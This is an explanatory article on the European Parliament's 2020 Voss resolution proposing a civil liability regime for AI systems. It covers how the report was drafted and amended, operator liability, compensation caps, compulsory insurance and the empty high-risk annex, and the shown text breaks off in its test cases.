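# The European Parliament's 2020 proposal on civil liability for artificial intelligence (the Voss report)

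## The gap in liability law and how the report came about

The Voss report is a resolution that the European Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on who pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures people or damages their property. Parliament's proposal never became law, and the Commission put forward a different one in 2022.

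The resolution is informally named after Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group, who drafted it for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee (JURI). The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), as it is officially titled, contains 28 numbered paragraphs of opinions and requests, followed by a complete draft regulation of 15 articles. It defines an AI system broadly, as software or a device that simulates intelligent behaviour and acts with some autonomy towards a goal. This covers both driverless cars and programs that score loan applications.

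### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

Civil liability is a duty to compensate the person harmed, as opposed to a fine or a prison sentence. The dispute over AI liability is mostly about what the injured person must prove before receiving compensation.

Suppose a neighbour fells a tree and it lands on your greenhouse. Under fault-based liability, the usual rule in Europe, the neighbour owes you money only if you can prove they were careless, for example by showing that they felled the tree in a gale. If it was a pure accident, or if the neighbour was careless but you can't prove it, you pay for the damage yourself.

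A presumption of fault reverses the burden of proof. In the example of the tree and the greenhouse, the court assumes that the neighbour was careless, and he is liable unless he proves that he took proper care.

Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm even if they did nothing wrong. In many EU countries, the owner of a car must pay on this basis when the car injures a passer-by. The passer-by has to show that the car caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. National laws often treat hazardous activities and animals the same way.

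Voss proposed strict liability, with capped compensation, for operators of AI systems listed as high-risk, and a presumption of fault for operators of all other AI systems.

### Voss's argument

Voss (2020), in *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime*, started from the rather conservative position that European liability law works well, that most AI systems do trivial jobs, and that many of them differ little from other software. He therefore considered the people a victim might sue, looking for cases where existing law would fail.

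Since 1985, the Product Liability Directive has made producers liable for harm caused by defective products. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the producer was careless. Voss thought claims against producers of defective AI systems should still be brought under the directive, and that any flaws in it should be fixed when it was reviewed.

Ordinary fault law is usually enough when an outsider, such as a hacker, tampers with the system, because breaking into somebody else's system is already a wrongful act. Voss saw a problem only where nobody can find the hacker or the hacker has no money.

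That leaves the person who runs the system, whom Voss called the deployer and the adopted text calls the operator. If a delivery company's drone falls on a pedestrian, and there is no sign of a hacker and no one can identify a defect, the pedestrian can sue only the company. Without a contract, the pedestrian must rely on fault law and prove that the company was careless.

Voss expected many such claims to fail because AI systems are opaque, connected and autonomous. Because they are opaque, it may be extremely expensive or even impossible to establish which piece of code or which input caused the harm. Because they are connected, the bad input may have come from another system or from outside data. And because they are autonomous, the company can reply that the drone chose its own course and that it had no control over the choice. In an interview from early 2020, reprinted in EU Reporter's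 *Why is regulating #ArtificialIntelligence important in Europe?*, Voss said that when an AI system malfunctions, it becomes hard to tell whether anyone was negligent. He gave the examples of a robot that hurts a pedestrian and a robot that makes a mistake in surgery. By May he distinguished between these cases, because a surgical patient is a known person who has normally agreed to the operation, whereas the people on a public square don't know that the system is there.

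Voss argued that the operator should be liable because it decides to use the system, has the main control over its risks and profits from running it. He considered it a widely accepted principle of liability law that a person who creates a risk for the public should either reduce it beforehand or pay for it afterwards. Holding the operator liable is also practical because, with so many firms involved in one system, the operator will often be the first party the victim can identify. The EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020) quotes Voss comparing the operator to "the owner of a car or a dangerous animal".

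The two arguments support different rules. If the problem is that victims can't prove fault, it is enough to presume fault and require the operator, who has the records, to prove due care. Strict liability goes further and makes even a careful operator pay, so Voss needed the second argument, that operators create a risk and profit from it. By October he was stating the case in those terms. In an EPP Group statement on the day of the plenary debate, he described the aim as making operators of high-risk systems pay "when there is neither a defect nor a fault".

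The comparison with a car is also imperfect. A driver steers the car, while the operator of an autonomous system chooses whether and where to run it, and a company elsewhere may be changing its behaviour every week through updates. Voss's draft kept that company, the backend operator, out of the new regime and grouped it with producers. The members who revised the draft disagreed, noting that the backend operator might have more control over the risk than the frontend operator who switches the system on. They therefore extended the word "operator" to both, except where the Product Liability Directive already covers the backend operator. The comparison with an animal, which Parliament dropped from its justification of operator liability, arguably fits an autonomous system better, since a dog's keeper is liable for behaviour the keeper did not choose.

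Nobody could say how large the gap was. Voss reasoned about how lawsuits would go, without a record of lawsuits that had gone wrong. The European Parliament acknowledged that high-risk systems of this kind were still very rare, that the discussion was mostly about the future, and that insurers had no historical claims data. In October, Voss himself spoke of "one potential legal gap", which seems a fair description for 2020. His reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it does not show how many people would otherwise have gone without compensation.

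### Why the AI system itself would not be liable

The law could treat a machine as the wrongdoer when it commits a harmful act that no human clearly chose. Parliament had been interested in this idea. Euronews reported in January 2017 on a JURI proposal that referred to robots as "electronic persons". The resolution that followed in February asked the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run (EU Reporter, *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*, 2017).

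Three years later Voss called any discussion of legal personality for AI "obsolete" because current systems are far from the conscious robots of science fiction. That doesn't settle much by itself, since companies have legal personality and nobody thinks they are conscious. The paragraph on causes makes a better argument, that harm from an AI system is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with it. (Voss had written "always"; the committee added "nearly".) Even when a victim can't trace the harm to a particular human decision, the law can still hold responsible the people who create, maintain or control the risk. The AI system itself then doesn't need to be liable, and the European Parliament concluded that giving AI systems legal personality was not necessary.

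### A request the Commission could refuse

In the EU, the elected Parliament amends and votes on laws together with the Council, which represents the national governments, but in general only the Commission can propose them. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament to formally request a proposal through a legislative-initiative resolution. The Commission can refuse, but it must give its reasons. Even if the Commission had accepted Voss's draft word for word, the text would still have had to pass through Parliament and the Council in the ordinary way.

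The members, including Voss, also wanted the law to be a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. A directive instead sets a goal, and each country writes its own law to reach it. In the interview that EU Reporter reprinted, Voss complained that recent directives, including the one on copyright, would end up as 27 national laws that interpret the same rules differently. Since data crosses borders freely, he thought the EU should stop using directives for digital matters altogether.

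### From the robotics resolution to the vote

Parliament had already made a similar request in its robotics resolution of 16 February 2017, drafted by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg social democrat. JURI had backed her report in January by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), and the full Parliament passed it by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. A large part of the resolution dealt with liability. Members urgently wanted legislation for self-driving cars, with compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund so that every accident victim would be fully compensated.

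In November 2019 the Commission's group of legal experts published a report on liability for AI and other new digital technologies. It recommended strict liability for operators where a technology runs in public places and can typically cause significant harm, and it defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. Voss's case for operator liability is similar. The split into frontend and backend operators also has an academic source. The University of Vienna's *JURI recommendations on liability regime for AI adopt concept of ‘frontend operator’* (2020) credits the concepts of strict operator liability in JURI's report to the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst.

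JURI had commissioned its own study, in which Bertolini (2020) argued that the party best able to control and manage a technology's risk should be strictly liable, so that victims would have a single party to sue. Bertolini also thought each technology should have its own rules. Parliament called sector-specific rules preferable but asked for one framework for all AI because it wanted equal standards across the Union.

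On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a document setting out policy ideas for consultation, together with a report on what AI, connected devices and robotics meant for safety and liability. JURI called an extraordinary meeting for the following day with commissioners Didier Reynders (justice) and Thierry Breton (internal market), according to Renew Europe's *Ethical considerations must come first in Europe’s AI strategy* (2020). Voss took at least one idea in his draft directly from the White Paper. The Commission was considering a voluntary certification scheme for AI, and Voss proposed that an operator who chose a certified system should count as having selected it with due care.

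Voss finished the draft report on 4 May 2020 and presented it to JURI on 12 May. According to Digital Watch's *AI features in European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee discussions*, contentious points in the committee's early discussions included strict liability for those who deploy or use AI and the lack of consistent definitions across the three AI drafts before JURI. Two other committees gave opinions: Internal Market and Consumer Protection, with the liberal Svenja Hahn as rapporteur, and Transport and Tourism, with Cláudia Monteiro de Aguiar of the EPP. Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's documents, lists 588 amendments on the file. One of the 70 from the transport committee would have stated that people are far less tolerant of errors by machines than by humans.

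The political groups settled most of their differences through compromise amendments at the end of September. The members widened the definition of operator and removed every entry from Voss's list of high-risk systems. JURI then approved the report on 1 October by 23 votes to none, with 1 abstention (European Parliament, *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*), and tabled it for the full Parliament on 5 October.

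In the plenary debate on 19 October, members discussed six reports together, three of them on the planned Digital Services Act for online platforms, so the debate covered upload filters and targeted advertising as well as liability for AI. Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, thanked Voss for dealing concretely with technologies such as the driverless car and for keeping the law from diverging between countries, according to the Estonian edition of the transcript, the European Parliament's *Digiteenuste õigusakt ja siseturu toimimise täiustamine* (2020). Voss argued partly on economic grounds. "Our economic survival is at stake", he said before the vote, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*. The Commission seemed receptive at this point, as Reynders had told an online seminar on 14 October that he intended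 to legislate on AI as early as the following year.

Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Parliament leads the way on first set of EU rules* reports that Parliament adopted two other AI resolutions the same day, one on ethics by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, and one on intellectual property by 612 to 66, with 12 abstentions.

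## Who would have paid, when and how much

### The operator

Under the draft regulation, an injured person would claim against the operator of the AI system. Article 3 defines two kinds of operator. A frontend operator is anyone who has a degree of control over a risk connected with running the system and who benefits from running it. A backend operator is anyone who continuously shapes what the technology does, supplies it with data and essential technical support, and therefore also has a degree of control. "Control" means any action that influences how the system runs, and so how much risk it poses to other people. Examples include determining the system's input or output and changing one of its functions.

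Voss's draft report for the European Parliament had a narrower definition of who would be liable as an operator. The deployer was the person who decided on the system's use, controlled the risk and benefited from its operation. The draft grouped the backend operator with producers, so a victim could have claimed compensation from it only by proving a defect under the Product Liability Directive. When members added the backend operator to the definition, they also dropped the condition that an operator must decide on the system's use. Much of the new wording on control matches amendments by Javier Nart, a Spanish member of the liberal Renew Europe group, listed in Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)*.

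To see how the definition works, suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose language model that another company developed and hosts on its own servers. The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to a customer, who ends up in hospital.

The pharmacy chain is clearly a frontend operator, since it writes the chatbot's instructions and profits from the service. The developer looks like a backend operator, since it changes the model with every update and the chatbot can't run without its servers. But the definition joins its conditions with "and", which suggests that all of them must be met, and Galbois-Lehalle (2021), in *AI and Civil Liability*, asked whether a company that buys its data from somebody else would still qualify. The exception for backend operators already covered by the Product Liability Directive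 might apply too. In 2020 it was unclear whether the directive applied to digital services, and Parliament asked the Commission to settle the point. If the pharmacy chain had instead run a downloaded model on its own computers, with no further support from the developer, the developer would not have been a backend operator.

The customer's own position is uncertain. He determines the chatbot's input by typing a question, and he benefits from the answer, so on a literal reading he is a frontend operator too. He would then have no claim, because only an "affected person" receives compensation and Article 3 excludes operators from that term. Parliament can't have meant this, since recital 11 implies that some users are not operators, but the articles don't define which users are. The exclusion probably does apply to the owner of a driverless car, so an owner injured by the car could not use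 the regulation against the company that updates its software.

### Producers and joint liability

The operator is often also the system's producer. Under Article 11, the regulation takes precedence over the Product Liability Directive if the producer is the frontend operator or the only operator. If the producer is a backend operator and there is another operator, the directive applies to the producer instead. A carmaker that ran its own robotaxis would be liable under the regulation. If it sold the same cars to a taxi company and kept updating them, the taxi company would be liable under the regulation, and an injured pedestrian would have to prove a defect to get compensation from the carmaker.

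Parliament also wanted the revised directive to count backend operators as producers. If the Commission had granted both requests, the regulation would again have excluded most backend operators, roughly as Voss's draft had done. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, also considers that the proposal did not fully clarify manufacturers' responsibility.

Where a system has several operators, they are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can demand the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose the developer in the pharmacy example does count as an operator, and the customer's loss is €100,000. The customer can collect all of it from the pharmacy chain. Once the chain has paid in full, Article 12 lets it recover part from the developer, in proportion to the control each had over the risk. If a court finds that the developer had 70% of the control, the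 chain gets €70,000 back. If the developer is bankrupt, the chain bears the whole loss.

Voss's draft had divided compensation equally among the liable operators unless there was reason to do otherwise. Shares based on control are fairer when one company designs the system and another merely switches it on, but Parliament gave courts no method for measuring control, and the two companies would presumably spend heavily on disputing it. Nart had proposed that only the operator with the most control should be strictly liable. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, kept Parliament's test of control plus economic benefit but, like Nart, argued for a single liable operator.

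An operator can't avoid liability through its terms and conditions, because Article 2 voids any agreement with the injured person that limits his rights under the regulation. The article doesn't clearly cover contracts between two operators, so a model developer could perhaps require its business customers to give up their claims against it. Parliament only asked the Commission to look into whether legislation on such clauses was needed.

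### Strict liability for listed systems

Article 4 would apply to systems on the high-risk list, which the Commission would update. If a listed delivery drone fell on a pedestrian, the operator would have to pay, even if it had maintained the drone perfectly. It also could not avoid liability by arguing that the drone had acted autonomously, which was the defence Voss had worried about.

The operator would not have been liable if force majeure caused the harm. Parliament did not define the term, which lawyers generally use for an outside event that nobody could have prevented, such as a freak storm. Article 4 has no exception for hacking, so the operator would presumably have paid for harm done by a hijacked drone unless a court treated the attack as force majeure.

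Compensation would fall if the pedestrian was partly to blame, and both sides could use the drone's data to argue about who was at fault. Under Voss's draft, the operator owed nothing if the victim was solely or "predominantly" responsible. The members deleted "predominantly", so a pedestrian who was 80% to blame could still recover some compensation.

### Presumed fault for all other systems

For a system that is not on the list, Article 8 presumes that the operator was at fault. The operator can disprove this by showing that somebody activated the system without the operator's knowledge, despite all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent that. It can also do so by showing due diligence, which means choosing a suitable system for the task, putting it properly into operation, monitoring it, and regularly installing all available updates. As with listed systems, the operator is not liable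 if force majeure caused the harm, but it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

Recital 18 makes the second route easier. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. They help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties by themselves.) It includes the presumption for certified systems that Voss took from the White Paper, and adds two more. An operator who regularly monitored the system and reported possible irregularities to the manufacturer is presumed to have run it carefully, and one who installed every update is presumed to have maintained it carefully. Putting the system into operation is the only step without a presumption.

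These presumptions partly offset the advantage that the presumption of fault gives the victim. If the pharmacy chain has a certificate, a monitoring log and a record of updates, it has nearly escaped liability, and the customer must look for a mistake that the paperwork doesn't show. This is defensible, because a small operator may know little about the algorithm it uses, and Parliament wanted to expect less of consumers than of professionals. But some victims are left little better off than under ordinary fault law.

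Producers must give information to the customer or the deployer on request, to the extent that the significance of the claim warrants it. Voss's draft required them to give it only to the deployer, to help the deployer prove that it was not at fault.

The scheme makes an exception for hacking. If a third party tampers with an unlisted system and can't be traced or has no money, the operator is "nonetheless" liable. This probably means that even a careful operator pays, though it could be read as barring only the excuse that somebody else did it, which would leave the due-diligence defence in place. On the more likely reading, the operator is strictly liable, even though the article is titled "Fault-based liability for other AI-systems" and covers systems that Parliament considered less dangerous. Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)* records that Gebhardt,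 a German social democrat, proposed limiting the duty to operators who were themselves at fault, but the adopted text does not include her limitation.

### Causation

Under either regime, the claimant has to prove that the AI system caused the harm. The presumption in Article 8 concerns only fault. According to recital 7, the mere operation of an autonomous system is not enough to admit a claim.

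Proving that an AI system caused an injury is easy for a pedestrian hit by a drone, but much harder for a patient who believes that a diagnostic program delayed her treatment, because her disease might have progressed anyway. The European Parliament acknowledged that the opacity of AI systems could make it harder to link harm to the behaviour that caused it. The proposed regulation helps somewhat, since the patient has to trace her injury only to the system, not to a particular line of code or engineer's decision. If she can't do that, she receives no compensation under either strict liability or presumed fault.

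### Kinds of harm and time limits

The proposed regulation would have covered death, injury, and damage to health or property, including a company's property. Voss had left out immaterial harm, such as humiliation or damage to a person's reputation, because he thought anti-discrimination, consumer and data protection law already dealt with it better.

The members added "significant immaterial harm", but only where it results in a verifiable economic loss. If an AI system wrongly labels a self-employed caterer a fraudster and her clients cancel, she could claim the lost income, which a court might work out from her average revenue in past years. She could not claim for the distress alone. Parliament asked the Commission to study national laws and evaluate whether the addition was necessary.

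Claimants would have had 30 years from the harm to sue over death or injury caused by a listed system. For property damage and immaterial harm, the limit would have been 10 years from the damage or loss, or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ended first. If a system malfunctioned in 2025 and a building cracked in 2030, the owner would have had until 2040 to sue. If the cracks appeared only in 2050, the owner would have had until 2055. For unlisted systems, Article 9 left time limits to the country where the harm occurred.

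### The limits on compensation

Article 9 also leaves the amount of compensation for unlisted systems to national law, while compensation for listed systems has fixed limits. Galbois-Lehalle pointed out that the victim of an unlisted, supposedly safer system could therefore sometimes recover more.

In Voss's draft, the deployer of a listed system would pay at most €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for damage to property. Each limit applied to a whole incident, however many people it harmed. If their combined claims exceeded the limit, each person's payment would shrink in proportion.

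The adopted text lowers the maximums to €2 million and €1 million, both of which Nart had proposed. It isn't clear whether they limit the payment to each victim or the total paid to all victims. Article 5(1) now sets the €2 million for the death or injury of "an affected person", which suggests that each victim can receive up to that amount. But the members kept the old Article 5(2), which reduces payments to several victims until their sum fits within the maximum, and this only makes sense if the maximum is still a total.

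The difference is enormous. Suppose a driverless bus hits eight people, each of whom has losses of €1.5 million, or €12 million altogether.

| Rule | Operator pays in total | Each victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| Draft report: €10 million per incident | €10 million | €1.25 million |
| Adopted text, if the limit is per person | €12 million | €1.5 million |
| Adopted text, if the limit is a total | €2 million | €250,000 |

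The changed wording suggests that the members had a limit per person in mind. Recital 16 also suggests this. It justifies the low ceiling by saying that the regulation deals with harm to a single person from a single operation, whereas the Product Liability Directive deals with a number of products or a whole product line with the same defect. But a court would hesitate to ignore Article 5(2), and the wording of the articles alone better supports reading the limit as a total. On that reading, the recital's reasoning would fail, because one operation of a bus or a drone can harm many people.

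On either reading, a single badly injured person does worse than under Voss's draft. Someone who needs €5 million for a lifetime of care would have received all of it under the draft and would now receive €2 million. Article 2 preserves other claims against the operator, for instance under contract or product liability law, but it doesn't mention ordinary fault law, so it is uncertain whether the victim could sue for the remaining €3 million by proving negligence.

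Article 6, which explains how to calculate compensation, also appears to contain a drafting error. Its second paragraph covers the medical costs and lost earnings of injured people who survive, "within the amount set out in Article 5(1)(b)", which is the limit for property damage. Read literally, a survivor could receive at most €1 million. The mistake was already in the draft of May 2020. Gebhardt and Nart both tabled amendments to that paragraph, but they only replaced the word "deployer".

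Gebhardt wanted no limits on compensation. Her amendments 335 to 355 would have deleted both maximum amounts and the rule on reducing payments, and renamed Article 5 "Full compensation for damages". According to Parltrack, she argued that full compensation is part of a fundamental right to redress, and that victims should receive it whatever the system's risk category. Her version also covered non-material harm and lost or leaked data, and divided liability differently between frontend and backend operators.

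Her amendments on full compensation failed, though recital 5 still includes the principle that victims need a right to "full compensation". Nart proposed that sentence, and had also proposed the lower limits. A limit makes an operator's exposure easier to insure, and Parliament tied the insurance duty to these amounts. But it is hard to see how a regulation can promise full compensation and also cap compensation for a catastrophic injury at €2 million.

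### Compulsory insurance

Operators of listed systems must carry enough insurance to pay the amounts in Articles 5 and 6. The frontend operator has to insure the operation of the system, and the backend operator has to cover its services with business liability or product liability insurance. An operator whose compulsory insurance under another law already covers these amounts doesn't need a second policy. Operators of unlisted systems have no duty to insure, even though the hacker rule can make them liable without fault and the regulation sets no limit on what they would then pay.

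Parliament modelled the insurance requirement on the EU directive on motor insurance. Under that directive, a crash victim can claim directly from the insurer, and every country has a body that pays when the vehicle was uninsured. Parliament's draft regulation has neither safeguard, and it sets no penalty for an operator who fails to insure.

Insurers set premiums from records of past claims, and hardly any existed for autonomous AI systems. But Voss wrote in the explanatory statement to his draft that insurers were already developing products for AI, and that the market would provide an adequate solution if new cover was needed.

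In paragraph 25 of the adopted text, the European Parliament warned that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably produce one-size-fits-all policies at disproportionately high premiums, and that operators would buy the cheapest policy instead of the best cover. Recital 22 calls for an investigation into how and under what conditions AI liability is insurable, with a view to attaching the insurance to the product and not to the responsible person. Most of these doubts came from Nart's amendments, as listed by Parltrack. Parliament kept the duty to insure anyway, and asked the Commission to work with insurers on affordable cover. The unclear limit on compensation would have made this harder for insurers, because the insurer of a bus that hit 50 people could owe either €2 million or €100 million, depending on how the limit was read.

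Parliament did not want an EU fund to fill the gaps with public money. Voss considered such a fund an unnecessary burden on taxpayers and complained that people were using hypothetical scenarios to lobby for one. He thought national governments could set up temporary funds, as they had before, if there were a disaster on the scale of a large terrorist attack. Gebhardt, who wanted to delete the insurance duty, proposed a permanent fund for cases without insurance cover.

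The adopted text moved a little towards her position. Recital 22 encourages countries to set up temporary funds for cases where losses far exceed the limits. It suggests that these funds could also cover harm from a system that is uninsured because it has not yet been classified as high-risk. Countries would not have been required to create such funds.

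## The list of high-risk systems and why it was left empty

Strict liability, compulsory insurance and the limits on compensation would have applied only to AI systems on the high-risk list, an annex to the draft regulation. Voss's draft listed five kinds of system. The text the European Parliament adopted has only the heading "Annex" with an ellipsis in square brackets below it.

### What makes a system high-risk

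Under Article 3(c), an AI system that operates autonomously is high-risk if it has a significant potential to harm one or more people "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Whether the potential is significant depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, how far the system makes its own decisions, and how and in what context people use it. The members added the autonomy and context factors to Voss's version.

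"Random" refers to who is harmed. According to recital 13, when a high-risk system starts running, most of the people it might harm are unknown, such as people in a public square or a neighbouring house. The recital contrasts this with systems that involve specific people who have usually agreed to their use, for instance in hospital surgery or a sales demonstration in a small shop.

In Voss's draft for the European Parliament, the harm also had to be "impossible to predict in advance". Taken literally, this would have excluded the systems he wanted to include, such as driverless cars, because it is predictable that some will hit pedestrians, even if nobody can say which ones. The adopted wording avoids this problem and resembles the test in the Product Liability Directive, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. But it makes the classification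 depend on what people are used to. If delivery robots knocked somebody over every few weeks and the public came to expect it, the robots would arguably no longer be high-risk, even though they were no safer than before.

Recital 13 breaks the factors down further. Severity includes the number of people affected, the total value of the damage, harm to society and, since the members' revision, effects on fundamental rights. Likelihood depends on the role of the algorithm in the decision, the complexity of the decision and whether its effects are reversible. Reversibility seems to belong under severity, because whether an injury is permanent doesn't affect how likely it is. The recital has no thresholds and no method for weighing the factors against each other, so experts could easily disagree about a system that rarely fails but kills someone when it does. With a list, the Commission would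 settle such questions in advance instead of leaving them to the courts in each lawsuit.

### Voss's five entries

Each entry in the draft annex combined a type of system with a "critical sector". Three were in transportation:

- unmanned aircraft, as defined in EU aviation law
- vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over, either under certain conditions (level 4) or everywhere (level 5)
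- autonomous traffic management systems

The other two, in a sector called "assistance", were autonomous robots and autonomous cleaning devices for public places.

The entries vary a lot in precision. The levels of automation come from an engineering standard, SAE J3016, so a manufacturer can tell fairly easily whether its car is covered. "Autonomous robots" could mean anything from a robot that carries hotel luggage to one that lifts patients out of bed, and the draft did not define "assistance". Voss knew the list was rough, and wrote in a footnote that it should aim for the level of detail in the EU's vehicle approval rules, which divide vehicles into exact categories.

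All five entries concern machines that move among people or direct traffic. Voss included no system that only makes decisions about people, such as a program that scores loan applications. He also left out face recognition because he thought data protection law already covered its unauthorised use.

### The effect of an empty list

Article 8 applies presumed fault to AI systems that are not on the list. With the list empty, it would have covered every AI system, including drones and driverless cars. Articles 4 to 7, which contain strict liability, the insurance duty, the limits on compensation and the special time limits, would not have applied to any system.

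A victim's lawyer could have argued that a driverless car is high-risk even if it isn't listed, but the argument would probably have failed. Article 4(1) makes operators of "high-risk" systems strictly liable, and the definition of high risk doesn't mention the list. However, Article 4(2) calls the list exhaustive, and both recital 17 and paragraph 20 of the resolution leave unlisted systems under fault-based liability.

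Parliament asked for strict liability for high-risk AI systems but left the annex that was meant to list them empty. This mattered less in a request to the Commission than it would have in a finished law, because the Commission could have added entries to its own proposal, and Parliament and the Council could have changed them before passing it.

### The dispute among the members

Gebhardt, who negotiated the report for the social democrats, opposed having a list at all. According to Parltrack, her amendment 430 would have deleted the annex, and her amendment 275 would have deleted the definition of high risk. In amendment 253 she argued that sorting systems by risk is inappropriate at the liability stage, because by then the damage has happened and "the product has proven to be a risk product". She added that supposedly low-risk applications can also cause severe harm. In other amendments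 she objected that people would have different levels of protection depending on a classification they can't assess.

She proposed a two-step scheme for all AI systems. The victim would first claim against the frontend operator, who would be liable only if at fault. The operator could disprove fault by showing that it had regularly installed all available updates. If no fault could be established, the producer or the backend operator would be strictly liable.

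Suppose a delivery drone injures a pedestrian, and the delivery company has installed every update. Under the adopted text with its empty list, the company would owe the pedestrian nothing if it could also show that it chose a suitable drone, put it properly into operation and monitored it. Under Gebhardt's scheme, the pedestrian could claim full compensation from the firm that continuously updates and supports the drone's software, even if that firm had been careful.

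Her argument that the damage has already happened would apply equally to a bicycle that kills a pedestrian, yet the law can sensibly treat bicycles more leniently than cars. Liability rules also affect what people do before an accident, including whether they buy insurance or run the system at all. Her point about unequal protection is stronger. Two people with the same broken leg would have different rights because only one was injured by a listed machine, though neither had any say in what was listed.

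The scheme also has gaps. An operator could choose a wholly unsuitable system and still benefit from the presumption of due diligence by keeping it updated. Amendment 253 makes "the producer or the backend operator" strictly liable, but the matching amendment to Article 4 mentions only the backend operator. If a company ran downloaded software without ongoing support, there might be no backend operator to sue.

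Other members accepted a list but disagreed about whether it should be exhaustive. Emmanuel Maurel, a French member of the Left group, thought it should not claim to be, because courts might identify dangerous systems that were missing from it, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2014(INL)*. He also wanted to let the EU's Court of Justice make exceptions to fault-based liability for unlisted systems. Daniel Buda, a Romanian member of the EPP, proposed that the annex should list high-risk systems "exhaustively", according to Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Daniel BUDA related to 2020/2014(INL)*, and the adopted text includes his proposal.

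Marion Walsmann, a German member of the same group, wanted the Commission to write the list after the law had passed, with Parliament able to object. Her amendments 114, 212 and 306, listed in Parltrack's *44 Amendments of Marion WALSMANN related to 2020/2014(INL)*, would have removed the requirement to put the list in an annex.

Parliament did not explain in the resolution why it dropped Voss's entries. The amendments suggest that members disagreed less about the individual entries than about whether to have a list, who should write it and whether courts could go beyond it. Of the 430 amendments in the Legal Affairs Committee, Parltrack lists only two to the annex, Gebhardt's and number 429, whose text and author are missing from its overview. An empty annex was a convenient compromise because it kept Buda's closed list while leaving the choice of systems to the Commission, much as Walsmann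 had wanted. This explanation is inferred from the amendments, and the negotiators may have had other reasons.

### The case for a closed list

With a closed list, operators know in advance whether they are strictly liable. A company that plans to run cleaning robots in a railway station can look up whether it must buy insurance, and the insurer knows which machines the duty covers. Under Maurel's open list, a court could decide years after an accident that the robots had been high-risk all along. The company would then be strictly liable for a risk it had not insured, and insurers would have to charge for that possibility.

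The disadvantage of a closed list is that it does not cover a new and dangerous machine until somebody adds it, so its usefulness depends on the procedure for updating it.

### How the Commission would have updated it

The Commission would be able to add or remove systems and change their sectors by delegated act, which amends parts of an EU law under a power granted by Parliament and the Council. Before adopting one, it would have to consult a new standing body, the Technical Committee for high-risk AI-systems (TCRAI). National representatives would sit on the committee with businesses, researchers, consumer organisations and associations of affected persons. Parliament also wanted the stakeholders to include ethics experts, anthropologists, sociologists and mental health specialists.

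After the Commission adopted a delegated act, Parliament and the Council would have two months to object, or four if either asked for more time. If neither objected, the act would take effect six months after its adoption. Under Recital 14, the list of critical sectors should change at most once a year, to give businesses time to plan.

The Commission was supposed to review the list "without undue delay", and at least every six months. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish member of the conservative ECR group, wanted a review every three months (Parltrack, *23 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2014(INL)*). Parliament did not adopt this, but paragraph 17 of the resolution includes his request for a fast-track assessment of new systems. Parliament also wanted the Commission to start assessing a system's risk at the same time as the product safety assessment, so that a high-risk machine could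 not reach the market uninsured.

Even so, if a robot went on sale just after a review, it might be six months until the next one and another six before its listing took effect.

The proposal also set no firm deadline for filling the list. The six-monthly review appears in paragraph 16 and recital 14, while the articles only empower the Commission to change the list. That power would have expired after five years unless the legislators renewed it. If the Commission had done nothing, strict liability could have gone indefinitely without applying to any system.

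The empty annex also raises a constitutional problem, because the EU treaties bar the legislators from delegating decisions on the essential elements of a law. Adding a sixth type of machine to Voss's five looks like a technical update. With an empty list, however, the Commission would decide whether strict liability applied to anything at all, and an operator could plausibly argue in court that this choice belonged to the legislators. The Commission's best answer would be that Article 3(c) already contained the criteria, but those criteria are rather loose.

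### Repeated accidents with an unlisted system

In paragraph 21, Parliament addressed systems that cause harm before the Commission has assessed them. The operator would be strictly liable if the system had seriously harmed people or property in "repeated incidents". The Commission would then have to consider promptly whether to add the system to the high-risk list, and a listing would apply retroactively from the first proven serious incident.

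Suppose a delivery robot seriously injures one person in January and another in March, and the Commission adopts a delegated act listing it in September. Under Article 4(2), the listing takes effect the following March, too late to cover either injury. Paragraph 21 would instead make the listing apply retroactively from January, so it would cover both.

But no article of the draft regulation contains this rule. Article 8 has no exception for repeated incidents, and the only remedy for the victims in recital 22 is the optional compensation funds. If the Commission had copied the draft regulation exactly, the rule would have disappeared. Because the list was empty and no assessments had been made, the rule would have been the only way to hold any operator strictly liable under the new regime.

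Parliament did not say how many incidents count as "repeated" or whether accidents involving different operators count together, which it would have had to settle for the rule to work. Retroactive liability also undermines the main advantage of a closed list, because the robot's operator had no duty to insure it in January.

### Four test cases

A robotaxi fits the definition well. It drives itself among strangers and can kill them, and the second entry on Voss's list would have covered it at automation level 4 or 5. An operator could argue that harm is unlikely because its cars injure fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do. That is relevant, but countries with strict liability for ordinary cars don't require proof that a car is more dangerous than the alternatives. Whether the people at risk agreed to the ride matters only for deciding whether to list the robotaxi. Once it is listed,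 passengers and pedestrians can both claim.

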